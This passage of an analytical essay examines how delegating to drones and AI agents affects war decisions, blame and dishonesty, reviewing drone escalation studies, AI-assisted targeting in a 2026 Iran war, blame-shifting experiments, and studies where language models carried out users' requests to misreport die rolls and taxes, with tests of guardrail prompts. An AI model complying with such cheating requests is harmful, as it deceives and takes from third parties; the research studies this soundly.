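More recent incidents fit both parts of the theory. Russia has often flown drones into NATO countries, which typically try to shoot them down. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, aircraft intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down.

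Losing a drone rarely starts a war, and another possible explanation is that governments keep drones for missions that matter little. Lin-Greenberg counters that China flies them over disputed parts of the East and South China Seas and that the United States has sent them to the Baltic states. These examples show that governments use drones where the stakes are high, but not that they choose them as often for sensitive missions as for routine ones.

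### More confrontations, but fewer wars?

The number of serious conflicts equals the number of confrontations multiplied by the chance that each one becomes serious. Drones could make confrontations more common but less likely to escalate, and the result depends on which effect is larger. In the survey about the chemical weapons factory, officers were about twice as willing to launch the mission with drones as with bombers. If confrontations between states also doubled, serious conflicts would become less common only if the chance of escalation fell by more than half.

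The publisher's description of *The Remote Revolution* calls its findings conclusive proof that drones are far less destabilising than people have argued. The evidence for milder responses to drone losses is good, but the claim about stability also depends on how much drones change the chance that leaders use force. Seven wargames and a set of historical cases can't measure that change, and both effects must be estimated in the same units before they can be compared.

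Escalation is also an incomplete measure of harm, because an attack on people who cannot retaliate may kill many of them without leading to a wider conflict.

### Sixty days without Congress

The American campaign against boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific is one such case. It began on 2 September 2025, and by 2 November the United States had killed 65 people in 15 strikes on vessels it accused of smuggling drugs, according to Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*.

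The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into "hostilities", and to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress has authorised the operation. Shortly before the 60 days ran out, the Trump administration told lawmakers that the limit did not apply to its Caribbean boat strikes. An official said the law was about "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements*. Most of the strikes came from drones launched from ships too far away for anyone on the boats to endanger Americans.

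The Obama administration had argued similarly about Libya in 2011, although the limited danger to American forces was only one of its four reasons. Just Security's essay, which strongly criticises the boat strikes, points out that presidents of both parties have reported attacks as hostilities even when the attacks put hardly any Americans at risk. Bill Clinton did so in 1998 after firing cruise missiles at Afghanistan and Sudan. The advocacy group FCNL (2026) objects on constitutional grounds that the president has only a limited power to use force in defence, and that low expected harm to American troops doesn't enlarge it.

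Kaag and Kreps feared that drones would free leaders from needing popular permission to go to war. In the boat strikes, the government argued that it didn't need permission from Congress because its own forces were safe. But it made this argument two months into the campaign, so the case is better evidence that safety helps leaders continue an operation than that it leads them to start one. Congress might not have stopped the strikes anyway, since the Senate had recently rejected a resolution to block them. The same legal argument would cover cruise missiles, or crewed aircraft flying beyond the enemy's reach.

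### Do countries with drones fight more?

In *The Small-State Drone Advantage*, a master's thesis at Duke University, Hung (2024) tested whether combat drone ownership was linked to crises between countries. The data covered pairs of countries from 2000 to 2020, with at least one militarily weak state in each pair. Across 3,182 observations of a pair in a given year, each additional drone owner in the pair was associated with a 0.7 percentage point increase in the chance of a crisis that year. The standard error was also 0.7 points, so the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

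Hung could still have missed a moderate effect. Pairs without drones had a crisis in about 3.8% of years. The margin of error runs from a fall of 0.7 percentage points to a rise of 2.1 points, which would mean over 50% more crises. When Hung controlled for wealth, military strength, type of government and alliances, the estimate hardly changed but became much less precise.

The thesis measures whether a country is in a crisis, which is broader than whether its leader is willing to use force. A crisis can begin with a threat or an economic sanction, and a country counts as being in one whether it started the crisis or was the victim. Hung suggests that drones may embolden some weak states and deter the enemies of others, so that the two effects cancel out in the average.

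Drone ownership was also hard to measure. Reliable purchase dates were scarce, so Hung counted a country as owning drones from the year it first used one in an attack. Countries that bought drones but never attacked with them therefore count as non-owners, which could make drones look more closely tied to conflict than they are.

A stronger study would use purchase dates and separate the crises a country started from those started against it. In his dissertation, Lin-Greenberg judged that public data on drone operations were too sparse for large statistical comparisons, so he used case studies and experiments instead.

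Even with better records, it would be hard to tell whether drones lead to wars, because governments expecting a war have good reason to buy drones beforehand. *Drones Are Destabilizing Global Politics*, an essay in Al Majalla, lists recent wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine in which armed drones played a dominant part, and argues that drones make conflict "tempting and cheap". But countries at war use whatever weapons work, so drones would appear in those wars even if they had done nothing to cause them. To isolate the effect of drones, researchers would need a case in which some countries gained access to them for reasons unrelated to their plans. China's entry into the export market might provide one, although the countries that chose to buy from China probably differed from the rest.

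### What would have happened without drones?

American drone strikes rose from about 50 between 2001 and 2008 to about 450 between 2009 and 2014, according to the trade publication R&D World. These counts include attacks that would have happened by other means without drones. Suppose a country carries out 100 drone strikes in a year. Without drones, it would have used crewed aircraft for 60 of them and ground troops for 10, and would not have attacked in the other 30 cases. Drones then raised its total number of attacks from 70 to 100, an increase of 43%, but someone who looked only at drone strikes would have counted all 100 as new.

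The split varies between campaigns. R&D World also reports that US drones in Syria carried out 875 of 3,800 airstrikes between August 2014 and May 2015. The United States used crewed aircraft for the other strikes, so it could probably have used them for many of the drone strikes too. Iran's drone flights over Pakistan look more like additional actions. Lin-Greenberg notes that Iran had hundreds of crewed aircraft capable of reconnaissance but had rarely sent them into Pakistan's airspace. In 2017, after expanding its drone fleet, it sent drones across the border several times. Having more drones may have led Iran to make these flights, although it could also have had new reasons for wanting intelligence that year.

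Even experts can misjudge whether a drone endangers civilians more than whatever it replaced. Figures that Ord cites from Pakistan for 2004 to 2010 suggest that drones identified their targets more accurately than ground troops, though he had thought the opposite plausible. For each civilian killed, drones killed 17 intended targets, Pakistan's special forces 4 and its army 3. Other counts are less favourable to drones. In one that Ord also cites, American drone strikes in Pakistan killed between 416 and 951 civilians, out of 2,412 to 3,701 deaths in total.

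Ord observes that almost any new weapon makes war easier for the first country to have it, since the country would otherwise not adopt it. Once rivals have the weapon too, war may become as hard as before, or harder. The United States carried out most of its early drone strikes against opponents who had no similar weapons, but around 100 countries now have access to military drones. An increase in American strikes before 2014 is therefore a poor guide to what happens when both sides have drones.

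Ord adds that the answer may be different if one country gives up drones than if a treaty bans them everywhere, because other countries may use drones in place of different things. He still thinks the argument that drones lead to more war "retains significant force".

### What AI adds once pilots are safe

Walsh and Schulzke argue that making drones autonomous cannot further reduce casualties among people who are already far from the battlefield. AI might still protect soldiers on the ground if machines replaced them. For airstrikes, remote control already provided most of that protection. If AI makes leaders more willing to order airstrikes, it probably does so by reducing the effort involved (k in the decision rule).

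Choosing targets takes much of that effort, and the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how quickly it can now be done. The American military used the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform that runs on software from the company Palantir and helps commanders combine intelligence and select targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month. Many teams can work at once, however, and two large air forces could have hit many targets without Maven, so we can't tell from these totals how much it added.

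Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor interviewed, says such systems mainly serve to produce as many valuable targets as possible. He believes leaders have mistaken speed and scale for victory. By July, the American commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Making targets easier to find also makes it worthwhile to attack less important ones, so the number of strikes is a poor measure of progress.

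Speed can also make each strike more dangerous. Feldstein warns that operators have very little time to check whether a proposed target is legitimate.

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. News reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. Chennamkulath (2026) reports in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed but the military had not adequately updated its record. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July. The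 Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

An old record could have misled human planners too. In 1988, before such systems existed, the crew of an American warship mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He thinks AI that merely copies existing procedures can make the same errors faster, and that the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Without the Pentagon's findings, we can't tell whether Maven contributed to the error at Minab or only shortened the time someone had to notice it.

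These accounts describe how the United States and Israel fought the war, and none of them shows that faith in fast targeting influenced the decision to attack Iran. Such faith could in principle make a leader expect an easy victory and so attack more readily. Fast targeting from a distance also did not make the war safe for the side that started it. Nine months later, Iran was still striking American forces in the region, and Trump had acknowledged that the war probably contributed to his party's losses in the November elections.

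## Can people escape blame by acting through a machine?

Delegation can protect a principal from blame as well as from danger and effort. *Blame shifting* means delegating so that responsibility for a bad outcome falls on the agent. Machiavelli recommended it in the sixteenth century, advising princes to leave unpopular measures to others and grant favours themselves. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) cites a modern version from an advertisement by the McShane Group, which supplies temporary executives to troubled companies. The temporary executive makes the unpopular decisions and then leaves, so the permanent leaders can start "untainted by any residual negative feelings".

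Delegation could lower the moral cost, m in the decision rule, by making principals feel less responsible for harm or by making other people hold them less responsible. Either can happen without the other, as when a manager feels innocent but still loses her job. Researchers first studied both effects with human agents, then reused many of the same study designs with machines.

### Dividing money through another person

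Many of these experiments use the *dictator game*, in which one player receives some money and decides how much to give another, who has no say. Many dictators share the money even though they would earn more by giving nothing, which suggests that keeping everything feels wrong to them.

In 2010, John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber let dictators hire agents to decide how much to share. Dictators tended to choose agents who shared less, and recipients often ended up with almost nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher summarise the explanation as a diffusion of responsibility, in which the dictator feels less responsible and the agent feels they are carrying out orders.

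Bartling and Fischbacher tested whether other people also blame the dictator less by letting the victims punish. Groups of four students in Zurich shared 20 points, each worth about $2.40. The dictator could give everyone 5 points, or choose an unfair split that gave 9 points each to the dictator and a second player and 1 point each to the other two. The dictator could also leave the choice to the second player. One of the two potential victims could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

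Dictators who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. If they delegated and the second player chose it, they lost 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96. The share of dictators who delegated was 17% when nobody could punish them and 56% when a victim could. Under the threat of punishment, delegating was the most profitable choice, with an expected 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. When other groups played the game for ten rounds, victims kept sparing dictators who delegated, and more dictators delegated as the rounds passed.

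However, this blame shifting did not leave the victims worse off. When punishment was possible, 38% of groups ended up with the unfair split if dictators had to decide for themselves, and 39% if they could delegate. Many dictators who would probably have chosen the fair split delegated instead, and most of their agents chose the fair split. Without punishment, the shares were 65% and 80%, but with about 35 groups in each condition, that difference could be due to chance. Delegation probably did more harm in the 2010 experiments partly because those dictators could pick a selfish agent, while Bartling and Fischbacher's had to take whoever was in their group.

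### Go-betweens who decide nothing

People can escape some blame by acting through an agent, even if the agent makes no decisions. *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011) describes a game in which the first player could either divide $10 with a poorer player or sell an intermediary the right to divide it. The intermediary could not refuse. An observer could then reduce the first player's earnings. Observers took away an average of $5.22 from players who kept the whole $10 and $4.30 from those who sold the right for $10, although the poorer player got nothing in either case. In another version, which involved taking money from the poorer player instead of keeping the $10, using an intermediary did not clearly reduce punishment.

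Selling the right to an intermediary reduced the punishment by about 18%. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, delegating to a person who then made the unfair choice reduced it by about 69%. The games differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that principals escape most blame when their agent actually makes the decision. This matters for AI agents, which some observers may see as decision-makers and others as passive tools.

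Companies can benefit from the same leniency. In 2005 the drug company Merck sold the rights to two cancer drugs to a smaller firm, Ovation, which raised the prices. Some patients' monthly costs rose from $160 to $1,100. *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009) turned this case into an experiment. Some participants read about a company that raised the price of a pill from $3 to $9, and others read about a company that sold the rights to a smaller firm, which raised the price to $15. Participants then rated how unethical the first company had been on a ten-point scale. The average was 6.85 for the direct price rise and 5.05 for the sale, although the sale led to a higher price. Participants also rated a property developer 7.09 for building homes on land after removing only part of its toxic waste, but 5.80 for selling the land to another firm that removed none.

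A third group in each experiment saw both cases and judged the indirect harm to be worse. Paharia and colleagues conclude that the leniency comes from intuition and fades when people reflect. In later experiments, they found that people who compared the cases still excused indirect harm, but only to the extent that the principal seemed to have less knowledge of the outcome or less control over it. A principal who delegates may therefore be blamed less by readers of a news report that mentions only what happened, but not by investigators who ask what would have happened if the principal had acted directly.

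### Do principals feel less responsible when a machine acts?

In surveys, people usually say they don't want machines to make moral decisions. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, tested whether people would feel the same when they had to make the decision themselves. Participants chose between two real donations, either $5 for a mosquito net for one child or $7 for vitamin A for seven children. The net was the default, so helping more children required an active choice. This feature comes from the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.

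Participants could also delegate the decision, half of them to another participant and half to an AI. Neither group learned how the delegate would decide, and those who delegated never found out which donation the delegate chose. Hüholt and Szech paid out one donation in ten, and the choice did not affect participants' own earnings.

Among 800 participants, mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17% of those offered an AI delegated to it, compared with 6.75% of those offered a person. In larger samples representative of Germany and the United States, the shares were 27.8% and 18.3%.

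The larger study also varied whether donations were real or hypothetical. When they were real, 29.7% of people delegated to the AI and 15.9% to a person. When they were hypothetical, the shares were 25.9% and 20.7%. Real consequences thus made people more willing to delegate to a machine and less willing to delegate to a person. Hüholt and Szech had expected the first effect, because people have more reason to avoid a decision when it is real, but not the second.

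In the first experiment, 44% of participants who delegated to the AI wrote that it would make a better decision, and 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Far fewer participants delegated to a person, and of those, 4% wrote that the person would make a better decision and 44% mentioned handing over responsibility. Taken literally, these answers suggest that people chose the AI for its competence.

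Hüholt and Szech suspect that the belief in the AI's competence was partly an excuse. They asked everyone in the larger study to rate how well an AI can make such decisions, on a scale from 1 to 5. People who could delegate a real donation to an AI rated it 2.81 on average, compared with 2.63 when the donation was hypothetical. People who could delegate only to a human rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. None of them had learned anything about the AI's abilities, so being able to delegate to it seems to have raised people's opinion of it, especially when they had a real decision to avoid. The difference between real and hypothetical decisions is small, though, and people facing a real decision may have thought harder about what an AI can do.

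The evidence on how responsible delegators felt is weaker. Participants who delegated rated their own responsibility about 0.76 points lower, on a five-point scale, than those who decided for themselves. The gap was 0.24 points wider when the delegate was an AI, but this was partly because people who kept the decision felt slightly more responsible if they had turned down an AI than if they had turned down a person. Those who delegated to an AI felt only about 0.08 points less responsible than those who delegated to a person. Participants also chose whether to delegate, so some who delegated may have felt less responsible from the start.

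Nobody in this study could profit at another person's expense, and both donations would do good. The results show that people will hand a difficult moral choice to a machine, but they don't show that doing so makes people behave worse.

For *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman ran a dictator game in which participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient. Participants could involve ChatGPT in the decision, and it would then carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. Involving ChatGPT made the experiment much longer, but about 35% chose to do so, and they gave the recipient significantly less than other participants did. People who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to use it.

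Tontrup and Sprigman found that generous people were significantly more likely to involve ChatGPT. These people would normally give more, so their choosing it more often should have raised the amounts that recipients got. This counts against the explanation that selfish people were simply more likely to choose ChatGPT, and supports the interpretation that ChatGPT relieved people of a discomfort that would otherwise have held them back. In a control condition, an ordinary computer program followed the same procedure in place of ChatGPT, which helps to separate the effect of an apparently responsible agent from that of greater distance from the recipient.

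Using ChatGPT took participants time, which raised k in the decision rule, but many chose it anyway. The most natural explanation is that m fell. This is evidence that delegation makes each action more harmful to others, not that it leads to more actions. Köbis and colleagues also report more cheating when people delegate to a machine.

### Do other people blame them less?

The simplest machine in these experiments is a computerised die. In one version of Bartling and Fischbacher's game, dictators could delegate only to a die, which everyone knew had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. Dictators lost 4.64 points in punishment when they chose the unfair split themselves and 2.98 when the die chose it. Delegating to the die reduced their punishment by about a third, roughly half the reduction from delegating to a human agent in the main version.

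Bartling and Fischbacher had proposed a measure of responsibility that predicted no such leniency. It divides responsibility among players according to how much each one's action raised the probability of the bad outcome. In the main version, the dictator raises the probability by delegating and the second player raises it to 100% by choosing the unfair split, so they share the responsibility. A die is not a player, so under this measure a dictator who uses one is fully responsible. Victims may have been more lenient because rolling the die gave them a 60% chance of a fair split.

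Earlier studies that Hüholt and Szech review reached different conclusions about whether involving a machine reduces blame. In one, people punished decision-makers who had delegated to a machine less for a bad outcome than those who had delegated to a person. Another found no significant difference in perceived responsibility between all-human teams and teams of people and machines. Delegating to a machine can also reduce credit, since observers in a third study rewarded people less for choosing a machine as their delegate than for choosing a person.

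The clearest evidence that a machine can increase blame comes from four experiments with 1,801 participants in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026). The experiments described a bank employee who processed loan applications with either a colleague or an AI system. An audit then found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against some applicants, but did not identify which member had caused it. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100, where a higher number assigned more to the employee. In some versions, participants imagined being the employee.

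| Employee being judged | The team's mistake | Employee's share with a human colleague | Employee's share with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Discrimination (first experiment) | 41 | 48 |
| Someone else | Falsified clients' financial information | 51 | 65 |
| Someone else | Wrong file numbers on applications | 54 | 65 |
| Participant | Loans that clients could not afford | 48 | 59 |
| Someone else | Discrimination (fourth experiment) | 55 | 64 |
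| Participant | Discrimination (fourth experiment) | 45 | 56 |

In every comparison, participants assigned the employee more of the responsibility when the employee was paired with an AI rather than a human, by about 10 points on average. The seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference. In the fourth experiment, participants were 8 to 10 points more lenient towards themselves than towards someone else, but they were no more lenient towards themselves with an AI partner than with a human one.

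Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the result to perceived autonomy. People thought the employee had more freedom to choose than the AI, which works within limits that others set, so they expected the employee to question or override the AI. In the second experiment, this perception statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the AI raised the employee's share. A belief that AI lacks a mind did not explain the effect.

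Participants in these experiments only imagined the situation, so they faced no consequences for accepting responsibility. A loan officer who could be fired might be less willing to accept it. All four experiments were also set in the same imaginary industry, and Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their plans in advance. The results were consistent, however, which makes a chance finding unlikely.

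Working with an AI probably reduces a person's responsibility compared with working alone, but by less than working with a human colleague would. The AI received between 35 and 52 points out of 100. Nyilasy and colleagues did not test an employee working alone, but such a person would presumably have borne nearly all the responsibility. The die in Bartling and Fischbacher's game had a similar effect. Whether a machine raises or lowers a person's blame therefore depends on whether they would otherwise have worked with someone else or alone.

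How responsible people feel probably also depends on how much of the task they hand over. In Hüholt and Szech's study, participants who delegated gave away the whole decision and could not learn the result, and they felt less responsible. Nyilasy and colleagues described people who stayed on the team and could have stepped in. These people may feel more responsible working with a machine than with a colleague because nobody else on the team seems able to notice a mistake.

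### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails. This can happen even when the operator had little control over what the system did. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human takes the damage instead, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

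The death of Elaine Herzberg in 2018 shows how this can happen. An Uber test car in self-driving mode hit her as she crossed a road in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged the safety driver, who was behind the wheel to take over if necessary. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been watching a video on her phone, so she was partly at fault. But Uber had chosen to test the car on public roads with one person supervising it, and had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking.

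The bank employee in Nyilasy and colleagues' scenarios is in a similar position. The employee did not buy the AI system or decide how much checking it needed. The bank's managers, who are the principals, make those decisions, but participants could not assign them any responsibility because the slider included only the two team members. The finding that people hold the employee more responsible therefore doesn't show the same for the bank. The bank may even escape more of the blame if the public blames the employee.

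In the sales campaign from the decision rule, using an AI agent cost the firm 95, including 10 for the managers' unease, against a gain of 100. Suppose the managers put one employee in charge of the agent, expecting that person to take the blame if customers suffer. The managers' unease falls from 10 to 0, while the employee's fear of blame is as bad as a loss of 20. Total discomfort has doubled, but the firm's cost has fallen to 85, so the managers have less reason to hold back.

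An employee who foresaw this danger could demand 20 more in pay as partial compensation. The campaign would then cost the firm 105, and the managers would cancel it. But employees may not foresee how much blame they will attract, since the effect that Nyilasy and colleagues found is not obvious, and many can't bargain over their duties. Fear of blame might still make an employee check the AI's work more carefully, which would make each action safer without making the firm less willing to run the campaign.

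A principal who uses an AI agent without any staff has no employees to take some of the blame. If a self-employed mortgage broker lets an agent process applications and the agent discriminates, the broker both chose the agent and is the person nearest to it. People tend to hold the nearest human responsible, so the blame falls on the broker. Cheap AI agents may make this situation more common, because they let one person do work that used to require employees.

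Principals are therefore most likely to reduce their blame by using a machine when they would otherwise have acted themselves, when observers don't compare using the machine with acting directly, and when an employee stands between them and the machine. They are more likely to increase their blame when the machine replaces a human agent who would have made the decision and they remain close enough to intervene. None of these experiments directly tests the most relevant case, in which observers judge a manager who could have given a task to either an employee or an AI agent. The law may also assign responsibility differently from public opinion, and a principal who escapes blame may still have to pay for the damage.

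## Do people cheat more when a machine acts for them?

People who feel less responsible for an action may also behave worse when they delegate it. Köbis and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments in which people could earn a little extra by lying. People cheated far more when a machine did the reporting, and how much they cheated depended heavily on how they gave the machine its instructions.

### Reporting a die roll

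The first experiments used the die-roll task, a standard test of dishonesty. A participant watches a die roll on a screen, reports the number and earns one US cent for each point reported. Köbis and colleagues showed everyone the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple computer program do it. Each person used one of four randomly assigned methods.

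- *Own reports.* The participant reported each roll.
- *Rules.* For each of the six possible rolls, the participant entered the number that the program should report.
- *Training data.* The participant chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. One was honest, one sometimes exaggerated and one always gave a six.
- *Dial.* The participant set a dial with seven positions, running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

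A second study, with 801 people, offered the same methods of delegating but also let participants do the task themselves. About half delegated, whichever method they were offered. Honesty among those who delegated was nearly the same as in the first study.

| Method | Honest participants, both studies | People who delegated when they had a choice | Minimum share of cheats among everyone offered the method |
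|---|---|---|---|
| Own reports | About 95% | – | 5% |
| Rules | About 75% | 104 of 195 | 13% |
| Training data | About 50% | 103 of 201 | 26% |
| Dial | About 15% | 99 of 200 | 42% |

Dishonest people may have been more likely to delegate, so the last column compares everyone offered the dial, including those who turned it down, with the group that had no machine. This comparison is fair because the dial was offered at random. Even if everyone who turned it down was honest, about 42% of the people offered the dial cheated, compared with 5% of those who had to report for themselves.

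Köbis and colleagues' method of counting cheating exaggerates the effect of the dial. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have counted as a cheat 86% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. But participants were not choosing at random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as possible, and random choice would have produced about one in six. Köbis and colleagues also reached the same main conclusions when they compared the average numbers reported instead of counting cheats.

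### Asking without asking

Köbis and colleagues attribute the differences to *plausible deniability*, the ability to claim that one did not ask for, or know of, the wrongdoing. A participant who writes a rule that turns every two into a six has explicitly asked for a lie, while one who turns a dial towards profit has asked only for profit and left the program to work out how to lie. In Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*, Agne Kajackaite, an economist who did not take part in the research, suggests that lying may hurt people's self-image less when they only nudge someone else towards a lie.

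On this account, people who write exact rules should be as honest as people who report for themselves, because they can't deny what they told the machine to do. Köbis and colleagues had expected this, but honesty fell from 95% when people reported for themselves to 75% when they wrote rules. Delegation seems to make cheating easier even when the principal has to spell it out. Having something else tell the lie may be enough to make people feel distant from it, as it was with human intermediaries in earlier experiments. People also write the rule before the die is rolled, and they may find it easier to lie about a two that might come up than about one they can see.

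It is also hard to tell why the dial led to more cheating than the other methods. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues point out in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* that writing six rules, picking a dataset and setting a dial differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the cause. They gave all 788 participants a dial and varied two other things. Half could preview the numbers the program would report at each setting. Separately, half had a dial that ran from "maximize honesty" to "maximize cheating" instead of from accuracy to profit.

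The preview did not reduce cheating. The average final setting was 4.3 out of 7 with the preview and 4.1 without it, although participants used the preview, looking at an average of 7.5 settings before choosing, compared with 2.8 for those without it. The honesty and cheating labels had a much larger effect, lowering the average from 4.8 to 3.6. The most common choice changed from the maximum, chosen by 31% of participants with the original labels, to complete honesty, chosen by 30% with the new ones.

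Plausible deniability can mean claiming not to have known about the wrongdoing or not to have asked for it, and these results suggest that the second matters more. Participants cheated just as much when the preview meant they could no longer claim ignorance of what the program would do, but many stopped when the new labels meant they could no longer claim that they hadn't asked for cheating.

Another explanation is that people who see a setting called "maximize profit" in a paid study assume the researchers allow it. If so, they would see nothing dishonest to deny, and the dial results would overstate how many people knowingly cheat. But this can't explain every case, because 20% of participants chose the maximum even when it was labeled "maximize cheating". That is four times the share who cheated at all when reporting for themselves in the earlier studies.

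### Instructions in ordinary language

People usually instruct AI agents in words, as they would an employee. To compare the two, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people in their third study write die-roll instructions for both a human and a language model. The participants did not ask for significantly more cheating from the model than from the human. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same rate as with exact rules and far below the rate with the dial.

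Some participants hinted at what they wanted. One asked the agent to do the right thing but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad", according to Scientific American.

The fourth study used a tax task, with 695 participants in the final analysis. They earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare their income, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross as a tax. Cheating took money from a charity that most of them strongly supported. On average, participants wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%. The difference is statistically significant but small, and independent readers who didn't know whether each instruction was for a machine or a human noticed no difference. The gap looks somewhat larger in terms of hidden income, because participants wanted the machine to hide 17.1% of their income, about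 14% more than the 15.0% they wanted the human to hide.

These two studies provide little evidence that people are much more willing to ask machines than humans for dishonest help. The difference between delegating and acting in person is larger. About 25% of die-roll instructions asked for cheating, while only 5% of people in the earlier studies cheated when reporting for themselves.

### Who carries out a dishonest request?

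Human agents were much less likely than machine agents to carry out requests to cheat. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the die-roll instructions and offered them up to 50 cents for doing what the principal wanted, so refusing could cost them money. They still carried out only 42% of the requests for maximum cheating, while GPT-4 carried out 93%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In the tax task, the figures were 26% for humans and 61% for GPT-4. The gap remained when Köbis and colleagues gave each kind of agent the instructions written for the other.

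In the tax results in Köbis and colleagues' manuscript, human agents weren't always more honest than GPT-4. When a principal asked them to declare nothing, humans and GPT-4 each declared the full income 35% of the time. But humans hid only part of the income in 39% of cases, compared with 4% for GPT-4. The human agents' reluctance therefore reduced the amount of cheating more often than it prevented cheating altogether.

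A principal whose agent refuses can also try another. If agents decide independently, a principal would have to ask an average of 2.4 people to find one who complies, given a 42% compliance rate, compared with 1.1 machines at a 93% rate. In the tax task, the averages would be 3.8 people and 1.6 machines. A person who refuses might also report the principal.

Principals may be able to avoid refusals by choosing agents with a record of dishonesty. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues let participants pick an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

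### Which guardrails helped

A *guardrail* is an instruction or training measure meant to make an AI system refuse certain requests. Without added guardrails, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each carried out 98% of the requests for maximum cheating in the die-roll task, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Köbis and colleagues then tried three guardrail messages: a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a ban that read "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances".

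Each message appeared either in the system prompt, which the company deploying a model writes and users don't see, or at the end of the user's own instructions. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, usually refused to cheat with any of the three messages in either place. The other three kept cheating in most cases unless the ban came at the end of the user's instructions. All four cheated less in the tax task, where any of the three messages at the end of the user's instructions led to mostly honest reports from every model except Llama.

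Köbis and colleagues find this discouraging, because somebody would have to write a separate ban for each kind of cheating. In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview with two of the researchers, Zoe Rahwan adds that people who want to cheat are unlikely to forbid it in their own instructions. But users may not have to add the ban themselves. In the experiment, software added it automatically, and a company that sells an AI tax assistant could do the same for all its customers. This would be much harder for the maker of a general-purpose agent, who can't list in advance everything users might lie about.

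### Can total cheating rise if requests stay the same?

Köbis and colleagues expect people to cheat more when a machine acts for them, because machines refuse less often and people will delegate more. Their results indicate how large both effects could be. About 14% of the die-roll instructions were requests for maximum cheating. At that rate, if 1,000 people delegated to human agents, who carried out 42% of such requests, there would be about 59 cases of maximum cheating. If they delegated to GPT-4, which carried out 93%, there would be about 130. If the same 1,000 people reported for themselves, only about 50 would cheat at all.

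Replacing a human agent with a machine increases total cheating because the machine is more likely to follow instructions to cheat. Total cheating also rises when people delegate tasks they used to do themselves, because they ask an agent to cheat more than they would in person. If they asked for only as much cheating as they would do themselves, delegating those tasks would just move the cheating from people to machines.

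People may be slow to make either change, though. About half of participants delegated whichever method they were offered, although Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more would do so when the method was vague, since it let them cheat more comfortably. After trying both kinds of delegation and doing the task themselves, 74% of participants in the third and fourth studies said they would rather do similar tasks themselves in future. Most of those who had cheated also preferred this. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people might cheat less if doing such tasks themselves were the default.

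This preference may not hold for larger tasks. Having an agent report ten die rolls saves hardly any effort, but honest people have a good reason to delegate a tax return if an agent saves them hours of work. Some may then ask the agent to do things they would not have done themselves.

### Small stakes and no risk

Participants in the die-roll task could gain at most 25 cents by cheating. The researchers knew the true rolls but did not fine anyone for lying, so the principal's share of the harm in the decision rule, s, was zero. The main reason to be honest was the moral cost, m.

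These conditions make a change in m easy to detect, but they don't show how much it matters when more money is at stake. Suppose lying in person feels as bad as losing 40 cents, and lying through a dial feels as bad as losing 10 cents. Someone offered 25 cents would cheat only through the dial, but someone offered $1,000 would cheat either way. If the discomfort instead grows with the sum, and the dial still removes three quarters of it, the dial could affect large frauds too. Experiments with such small payoffs can't distinguish between these possibilities.

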